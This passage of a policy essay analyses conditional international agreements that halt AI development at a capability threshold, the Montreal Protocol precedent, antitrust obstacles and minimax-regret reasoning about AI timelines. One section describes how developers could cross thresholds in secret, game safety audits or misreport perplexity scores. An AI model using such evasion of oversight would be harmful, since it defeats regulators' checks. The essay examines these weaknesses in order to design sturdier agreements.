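The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on this in 2012, with climate change in mind. Students played in groups of ten. Each had some money set aside and another €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to every player in the group. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost every player a large sum. Before buying, players could propose a group target and pledge an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

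In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. If everyone bought 15 chips, each player spent €6 and got back €7.50. A player who then skipped one of the €1 chips would save 95 cents and lose €15, so nobody gained by cheating if they trusted the others to do their part. Groups almost always cooperated, both in this version and when the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

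In another version, players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any number of chips between 100 and 200. Within that range, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also got the 5-cent return but paid €1 for the chip. The chip was worth €2 to the group, so the ten players together did best by buying all 200. But each player did better individually by buying fewer, and cooperation collapsed despite the pledges.

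In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. The payoffs above suggest why. If the range is W chips wide, an individual gains from buying the last €1 chip only when 15/W + 0.05 is greater than 1, so the range must be narrower than about 16 chips. Reducing the uncertainty from 100 chips to 40 would therefore not change behaviour, but reducing it from 20 to 10 could.

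The players could cooperate while disagreeing about how bad the catastrophe would be, which is encouraging for AI, but they could not cooperate without a good idea of where the threshold lay. Nobody knows at what capability AI becomes catastrophic, and the candidate thresholds cover a much wider range than 16 chips in 150. More research on dangerous capabilities might not help cooperation until it narrows that range a great deal.

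The game differs from the AI race in several ways, though, and most of them make real cooperation harder. Players pooled their contributions, so one generous player could make up for a stingy one, but a single AI developer can cross the danger point even if all the others stop. No player gained from another's loss, while a country or company that reaches transformative AI first may gain enormously. In the uncertain versions, the players still knew that the catastrophe would cost them at least €10. They believed in it because the experimenters had told them about it, whereas some people who would have to sign an AI agreement think there is no catastrophe to avoid.

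Rival states have an advantage over the students, who chose once without seeing what the others were doing. States can watch each other for years and respond, and Mengesha's public registry of triggers relies on this.

Negotiators could remove the uncertainty by choosing a number, such as a log-perplexity of 0.7, as the threshold. Everyone would then know what counts as cheating, but the number alone would give no one a reason not to cheat. Cooperation held in the experiment because going below 150 chips cost every player €15, whereas nothing happens to a developer who trains a model to 0.69. The agreement therefore has to supply penalties.

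### Four ways a conditional agreement could fail

Someone has to declare that AI has reached the threshold. Safety institutes know how to test models and are independent of the companies, but each belongs to a government with a stake in the result. Suppose the American and Chinese institutes each detect a real crossing 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time, independently. If a halt requires both to agree, the agreement catches 64% of crossings and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If either can call a halt, it catches 96% and has a false alarm rate of 19%. The first rule lets each state veto its own halt, while the second lets a state that is behind stop its rival by declaring a crossing. The institutes would also have to agree on evidence far less clear than in this example, and Anthropic and METR spent months politely disagreeing about a doubling.

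A developer might also cross the threshold in secret, since its most capable models exist inside the company before anyone else sees them. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to deal with this among companies that admit them, though Zvi suspects that a determined company could game safety reports and audits without much difficulty. The United States and China have no such arrangement. A developer could easily misreport perplexity by quoting its score on harder texts, which would make its model appear further from the limit than it was. OpenAI's own figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot use to check them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more basic objection from Microsoft's AI chief, that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. A neutral body could test every model on the same secret set of texts, if companies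 allowed it.

States may be unsure who will lead when they sign, but by the time the threshold is crossed, one of them knows that it does. In the example with p, a state that signed with a 50% chance of winning might now have a 90% chance, so racing would be worth 4 to it and keeping its word 0. A common limit is hardest on this state, because it must stop while the others can continue until they reach the same limit. If the limit lasts longer than the state's lead, the others catch up.

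Crossing the threshold may also change what the leader believes about the danger. If the evidence raised the expected loss from disaster from 4 to 10, racing would be worth 20 × 0.9 − 20, or −2, and even the leader would do better to stop. A threshold based on visible and alarming behaviour might have this effect, but a small change in perplexity probably would not. The alternative is to penalise breaking the agreement, and in this example any penalty above 4 would be enough.

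Inspections designed only after the trigger would probably come too late, so inspectors, chip records and shared tests would have to be in place from the day the states sign. Only the halt would wait for the trigger. This makes the agreement more expensive for sceptics, who would pay for inspections from the first day. An early start also gives the parties practice, which is one reason Lifland sees some value in Anthropic's short wait.

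### Rules that tighten as evidence arrives

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how states can commit to future limits before agreeing on what those limits will be. When they signed it, scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. The first version required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to phase out these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

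The parties to the Montreal Protocol could move quickly because the treaty distinguishes between adjustments and amendments. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening the schedule for a chemical already listed takes an adjustment, which the parties can pass by a qualified majority if they fail to reach consensus. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years, so the parties have evidence when they decide. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gives reluctant states a reason to join.

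An AI agreement could copy this. States would agree to a mild limit now, give a standing panel access to test results, and let a qualified majority tighten the limit without a new treaty. Pachocki's series of limits would fit this procedure well. The procedure would also ease the dispute over who declares that a threshold has been crossed, because the parties would vote regularly on the next limit instead of facing one all-or-nothing decision.

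The precedent has weaknesses too. CFC producers were developing substitutes, and no government expected CFCs to decide a contest for world power. Tonnes of a chemical are also much easier to measure than what a model can do. The procedure, though fast for diplomacy, took three years to produce its first major tightening. If METR's time horizons double every four months, they double nine times in three years, and one and a half times in the six months before an adjustment takes effect. An AI version would need much shorter notice and a panel that reported every few months.

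The Montreal Protocol also imposed modest limits from the start, before anyone had established how much ozone damage was too much. It is a better precedent for starting with small limits and tightening them than for an agreement that does nothing until a threshold is reached.

### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

An agreement between the handful of companies that build most frontier models could be illegal in the United States, though it might be quicker to reach than one between states. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually hold plain agreements to limit output illegal without asking whether they had good effects. A promise by rivals not to train better models until some future date looks much like an agreement to limit output.

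Safety is a difficult defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that Congress had already chosen competition and a private group could not overrule it. AI companies could argue that they are setting a technical standard, which courts treat more leniently, and a rule about how to test models would probably be allowed. A shared limit on model capabilities would be much riskier. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same carries some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to collude.

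Antitrust law helps explain the order of Amodei's steps. A company can let evaluators in without making an agreement with a competitor, but he warns that some of the most important coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Companies may lobby together for a law that limits all of them, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government. The Justice Department can state in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement, although private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, and officials used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it for AI would require the government to treat an unrestrained race as a threat to national defence.

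A conditional agreement between American companies depends mostly on the US government, even if no other country takes part. Foreign competitors that don't join could continue developing AI, and the agreement may face similar objections under competition law elsewhere.

### The accord and the dialogue

The closest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and none of those measures starts at a capability threshold. A president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing it, so it gives companies little antitrust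 protection if they later agree on limits.

The signatories may try to build on the accord. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that they had agreed to develop standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Its audits could later supply the evidence for a shared threshold, but no signatory has promised to stop at one.

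The United States and China have agreed to less. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement obliges anyone to slow down. The incident channel could still help a later agreement by giving officials an established place to raise a suspected threshold crossing.

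*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) also called for international coordination, and Amodei wants it alongside continued export controls on chips. Chinese officials may resist that combination because they could see an agreement to slow down as a second restriction on top of the export controls.

The next decisions are likely to come in Washington. Business Standard reports that the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could revive efforts to write AI safety rules, and that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, so a law that set common limits, or let companies agree on limits themselves, might need enough votes to override his veto.

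## Where do probabilities enter policies that claim to use none?

A government can sign a conditional agreement, or pass a law with a capability threshold, without saying when it expects transformative AI. But its choice may make sense only under a particular forecast. An analyst can work backwards to find the policy's implied probability, the range of timeline probabilities at which the policy would have the highest expected value of the available options.

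### Working backwards from a choice

In the hypothetical loss table, strict rules lose 40 units on both the 2030 and the 2050 timeline. Waiting loses 120 on the 2030 timeline and 0 on the 2050 one, and "prepare and trigger" loses 60 and 10. Prepare and trigger is the minimax regret choice, and calculating it requires no probabilities.

If p is the probability of the 2030 timeline, the expected loss from prepare and trigger is 10 + 50p. This is less than the loss of 40 from strict rules when p is below 60%, and less than the expected loss of 120p from waiting when p is above one in seven, or about 14%. A minister who picks prepare and trigger therefore acts as if p were between about 14% and 60%, even if she refuses to discuss forecasts.

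The range depends on the losses, which are also judgements. If the loss from waiting on the 2030 timeline were 1,050 instead of 120, preparing would be better than waiting whenever p was above 1%. So a minister who prepares may think early arrival is fairly likely, or unlikely but disastrous, and her choice alone doesn't show which.

When a planner compares only two policies across two scenarios, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely. For example, strict rules do 20 better than prepare and trigger on the 2030 timeline and 30 worse on the 2050 one. Both methods compare 20 with 30 and favor prepare and trigger.

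### An option that nobody chooses

Suppose engineers now offer a fourth policy, an emergency shutdown system that could cut power to every large AI data centre in the country. It loses only 10 on the 2030 timeline, because officials could stop a dangerous system quickly. It loses 60 on the 2050 timeline, because the country would pay for it and put up with its false alarms for two decades.

| Policy | Loss, 2030 | Loss, 2050 | Largest regret with three policies | Largest regret with four |
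|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 120 | 0 | 80 | 110 |
| Prepare and trigger | 60 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Emergency shutdown system | 10 | 60 | – | 60 |

The smallest possible loss on the 2030 timeline falls from 40 to 10, so the regret of each original policy rises by 30 there. That raises the largest regret of prepare and trigger from 20 to 50. The largest regret of strict rules stays at 40, because it comes from the 2050 timeline. A government using minimax regret now switches from prepare and trigger to strict rules, even though it has rejected the shutdown system.

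Strict rules never have the lowest expected loss, whatever the probability p. Their loss is 40. The shutdown system's expected loss is 60 − 50p, which is below 40 whenever p is above 40%, and the expected loss of prepare and trigger is below 40 whenever p is below 60%. Under minimax regret, strict rules also lose to each of these policies when the government compares only that pair, but they win when it compares all four policies.

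This is menu dependence, in which an option that nobody chooses changes the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Chernoff gave no argument for this beyond his own sense of what is reasonable. The fault is well known (*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, 2026), but planners still use the rule.

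Whoever writes the list of options can steer the minimax regret choice. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if a policy is the best in any one scenario, adding a suitable option can make it the minimax regret choice. Suppose a lobbyist wants the government to wait. She adds a fourth policy to the original three, heavy subsidies for AI development, which she claims would lose 125 on the 2030 timeline and gain 80 on the 2050 one. The largest regrets become 120 for strict rules, 90 for prepare and trigger, 85 for the subsidies and 80 for waiting, so waiting becomes the minimax regret choice. The gain of 80 may be wildly optimistic, but officials have little reason to check the figures for a policy they are rejecting.

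People dispute whether several AI policy options are feasible. A worldwide pause, for example, might lose very little on a short timeline, such as arrival by 2030, if states kept to it, which is far from certain. Every modest policy looks bad on that timeline if an analyst counts the pause as an available option, but respectable if the analyst leaves it out.

Minimax regret has been defended even though it violates Chernoff's condition. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that whether breaking such a condition is a fault depends on the context. Manski asks instead whether the violation leads to worse results. He notes that when minimax regret gives a single answer, that option is never dominated, meaning that no other option matches it in every scenario and beats it in at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists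 agree on avoiding dominated options, and calls choosing among the rest the fundamentally hard part.

Strict rules pass Manski's test, since no other single policy does at least as well on both timelines. But a government that tossed a coin to choose between the shutdown system and prepare and trigger would have an expected loss of 35 on either timeline, compared with 40 under strict rules. If it could mix policies freely, the minimax regret choice would be 60% prepare and trigger and 40% shutdown system. That mix minimises expected loss only if p is exactly 50%, so allowing mixtures brings back an implied probability. A legislature can't usually enact a coin toss, so it may be left with strict rules, which don't minimise expected loss at any value of p.

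Combining regrets differently does not solve the problem either. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any continuous rule based on regrets is either menu dependent or equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. They suggest measuring each policy against the median option in each scenario, which makes extreme proposals less influential. In the example, this picks prepare and trigger from the original list, and still does when the shutdown system or the lobbyist's subsidies are added. This method makes manipulation harder, but they do not show that it always prevents it.

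Plain minimax, which considers only the worst loss, is not menu dependent. A government using it picks strict rules whether or not the shutdown system is available. But once it is available, no probability supports that choice either.

### How a list of scenarios becomes a forecast

Planners can also weight scenarios by choosing which ones to consider. Mengesha and colleagues admit this about their pilot, which weighted every crisis equally. Without weights, they write, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", while adding weights brings back the prediction problem the method was meant to avoid.

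Suppose such a library has four threats with eight scenarios each. A capability that helps only with loss of control over AI can score at most 25%. If the researchers split loss of control into two threats with eight scenarios each, the same capability could score 16 out of 40, or 40%, even if nobody believed that loss of control had become more likely.

Some official lists contain an explicit time limit. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead, and risks that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials applying the two-year limit in 2026 could plan for a danger from transformative AI in 2028 but not for the same danger in 2030. Lists can also stay in use after the forecasts behind them are out of date. American scenarios from the 2000s, which focused heavily on terrorism, were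 still shaping the list of government capabilities long after the threats had changed.

Minimax regret makes the choice of scenarios even more important, because a few extreme ones can determine the result. Britain's electricity operator recommends each year how much generating capacity to secure for a later winter. For the winter of 2019–20 it compared 19 scenarios, five main ones and 14 variations. Anderson and Zachary found that two extreme variations alone determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. The operator could have changed any of the other 17 without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 a government panel of experts raised concerns about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

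The same would happen with AI timelines. Suppose a government has to choose the year by which its safeguards will be ready. Each year that they are ready before transformative AI arrives adds a loss of 1 unit, and each year that they are late adds a loss of 3. If the earliest scenario is 2028 and the latest is 2050, the minimax regret choice is the middle of 2033, where the regret is 16.5 units in both of those scenarios. Adding scenarios for 2032, 2035 and 2040 doesn't change this choice, but adding one for 2100 moves it to 2046.

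This choice also implies a probability. Since being late is three times as bad as being early, a planner minimising expected loss would aim for the year by which she thought there was a 25% chance that transformative AI had arrived. Ending the list at 2050 therefore implies a 25% chance by the middle of 2033, while ending it at 2100 moves that date to 2046. An official who extends the list to 2100 "for completeness" has moved the implied forecast by more than 12 years.

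### Thresholds, budgets and defaults

A threshold also implies how likely the model was, before testing, to have the capability. In the earlier example of a company that gives its model ten test tasks, a missed alarm did ten times as much harm as a false one. Given that ratio, setting the alarm at five passes is best only if the chance that the model had the capability was between 9% and 35% before testing, and setting it at seven is best only if that chance was below 2%. A company that chooses seven is acting as if its model almost certainly lacks the capability, even if it describes the threshold as purely technical. If it sets the trigger below the danger point to allow time to respond, the size of the gap also implies a forecast of how fast models will improve.

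A budget split between timelines implies a judgment about both how likely each timeline is and how much success on it matters. Suppose a fund divides its money between projects for early arrival and projects for late arrival, and each doubling of the money for a timeline adds the same benefit if that timeline comes true. If success matters equally on both, the best split matches the probabilities, so a fund that spends 70% on early arrival acts as if early arrival were 70% likely. If success on the early timeline matters twice as much, the same split implies a probability of about 54%. When Ord leans further towards early arrival than its probability alone warrants, he is giving extra weight to success on that timeline.

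The probability that is easiest to overlook is in a policy's default, which applies before anyone has shown whether a model is dangerous. Under most if-then commitments, developers may continue until a test shows a dangerous capability. A stricter rule could use the same threshold but require them to stop until tests gave enough reassurance. The two rules differ only when the evidence is missing or unclear, which is common with frontier models. With the costs in the ten-task example, letting an untested model proceed makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 in 11. The EU reverses the usual default by presuming that models above its compute threshold pose systemic risk.

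Restrictions also need a default for how they end. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause. Development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. Both could begin under the same rules, but a legislature that sets an end date for a pause is betting that the danger will be manageable by then.

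### The case for stating the odds

If a choice usually implies some odds, it may be better to state them. Leonard Savage made the classic argument in 1954, three years after he published his paper on minimax regret. He listed conditions that a rational person's choices should meet, including the sure-thing principle. Roughly, under this principle, someone who would prefer a policy after learning that the timeline was short, and also after learning that it was long, should prefer it now. Savage proved that anyone who meets all his conditions acts as though they had given every scenario a probability and every outcome a value, then chosen the policy with the highest average value.

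The theorem shows only that a consistent chooser behaves as if they had probabilities, not that those probabilities are accurate. Later researchers reached similar results from other conditions. Anderson and Zachary sum up this work by saying that any rule without implied probabilities will somewhere break a condition one might expect of rational decisions.

Savage also thought plain minimax "ultrapessimistic", according to Manski, and complained that a person following it might ignore any amount of relevant evidence. If new research made the 2050 timeline in the loss table far more likely, a minister using minimax would still choose strict rules, because the 2030 timeline would still be in the table with the same losses. That is a serious fault for AI policy, where governments fund evaluations in order to learn from them.

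Ord says one of the mistakes he most often sees people make about timelines is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact. He describes people who avoid long projects because they would feel foolish if AI arrived first, even if such a project could do 10 or 100 times as much good as a quick one.

Formal minimax regret avoids this particular mistake because it measures how much each choice loses, not how foolish the chooser feels. Suppose a quick project achieves 1 unit of good no matter when AI arrives, and a slow one achieves 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The slow project's largest regret is 1 and the quick one's is 9, so someone using minimax regret would choose the slow project, as Ord probably would.

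Ord's objection is stronger when one of the scenarios is very unlikely. If the 2030 timeline had a 2% chance, the prepare-and-trigger policy would have an expected loss of 11, compared with 2.4 for waiting. A government choosing among the original three policies by minimax regret would prepare anyway. It could drop the 2030 timeline as too unlikely, but it would need a forecast to justify that.

### The case for leaving them open

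Savage's theorem does not give anyone good probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain's risk register, which had an influenza pandemic at the top from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to think a pandemic likely, but the country had prepared for influenza and was badly unready for COVID-19, partly because its plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

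A planner can also refuse to settle on a single number. The ministers might say that the 2030 timeline has a 20% to 50% chance, and that they have no reason to favour any figure in that range. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a similar reluctance in people who preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a way that no single set of probabilities could explain. Some kept this preference even after he explained which of Savage's conditions it broke.

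In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule for such cases, known as maxmin expected utility. The planner calculates each policy's expected result at the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the policy with the best of these results. For a range of 20% to 50%, the worst expected losses are 40 for strict rules, 60 for waiting, 35 for prepare and trigger and 50 for the shutdown system, so the ministers would choose prepare and trigger. The rule is the same as minimising ordinary expected loss when the range is a single number, and the same as minimax when the range runs from 0 to 100%.

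This rule avoids menu dependence. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that adding or removing options never changes how the rule ranks the others, but can change the ranking of a planner who minimises regret over the same range of probabilities.

But somebody has to choose the range, and one end of it can determine which policy is chosen. If the ministers widen it to 20–70%, the worst expected loss from prepare and trigger rises to 45 and they switch to strict rules. They are then disputing a forecast, namely whether the top of the range is above or below 60%. With the shutdown system on the list, they have also chosen a policy that no single probability would justify. Every rule seems to lack some desirable property. *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (Nordbrock, 1974) lists eight properties that a rational rule should have and finds that none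 of the common rules has them all. Nordbrock's own refinement of minimax regret does, but only for some kinds of problem.

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making have a more practical reply. They accept that a choice may imply odds, but they consider probabilities last, by asking what one would have to believe to choose differently. To prefer one of the original alternatives to prepare and trigger, one would have to put the probability of the 2030 timeline below 14% or above 60%. Two ministers who put it at 20% and 55% can therefore back the same policy without agreeing on the odds. This answers Savage better than the maxmin rule does, because it makes the probabilities explicit and requires only as much precision as the decision needs.

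The compromise works only if people put the probability of the 2030 timeline between 14% and 60%. Judging by their forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would probably put it below 14%, and some members of the AI Futures Project would probably put it above 60%. With the losses in the table, the first group would wait and the second would want strict rules, so the compromise would satisfy neither.

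The analysts can then redesign the policy to widen the range. If officials could respond fast enough to cut the loss from prepare and trigger on the 2030 timeline from 60 to 45, that policy would beat waiting and strict rules at any probability between 12% and 86%. If everyone also agreed that being caught unprepared would mean a loss of 1,050 instead of 120, the range would run from 1% to 86%, which is wide enough for both groups. A faster response and agreement about the stakes can therefore remove much of the need to agree about dates. Adding options can narrow the range again. Including the shutdown system lowers the top to 59%.

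### An audit for policies said to need no forecast

Anyone can use the same reasoning to check a policy presented as independent of any forecast. Rough numbers are enough, since the aim is to find out which assumptions the choice depends on.

1. Which options did the planners compare, and which did they leave out? For a policy chosen by regret, find the best option in each scenario, because the planners measured every other option against it. Remove it, or add a plausible rival, and see whether the choice changes.
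2. Which scenarios settle the result? Drop the earliest and the latest in turn. If the choice changes, ask how likely the planners think the deciding scenario is.
3. At what odds is the policy the best one? Work out the range, then repeat the calculation with the worst loss ten times larger and ten times smaller. Ask whether people with different timelines fall inside it.
4. What does the height of the trigger assume about how fast models improve, and about how likely the capability was before anyone tested for it?
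5. What happens when nobody knows? Check the default before the trigger, after an unclear test and at the end of any restriction.

Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The rule contains no arrival date for advanced AI. But a company may go ahead after the wait unless an agency extends it, so the rule relies on testers finding serious faults within about three months.

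The length of the wait also implies a judgement about odds. Suppose each day of waiting does 1 unit of harm and an uncaught serious fault does 10,000. A 75-day wait is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching such a fault by more than 0.75 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's similar rule would make the wait perhaps nine months, or about 270 days. Someone who accepts these harm figures but prefers 75 days is assuming that the extra 195 days would raise that chance by less than about two percentage points.
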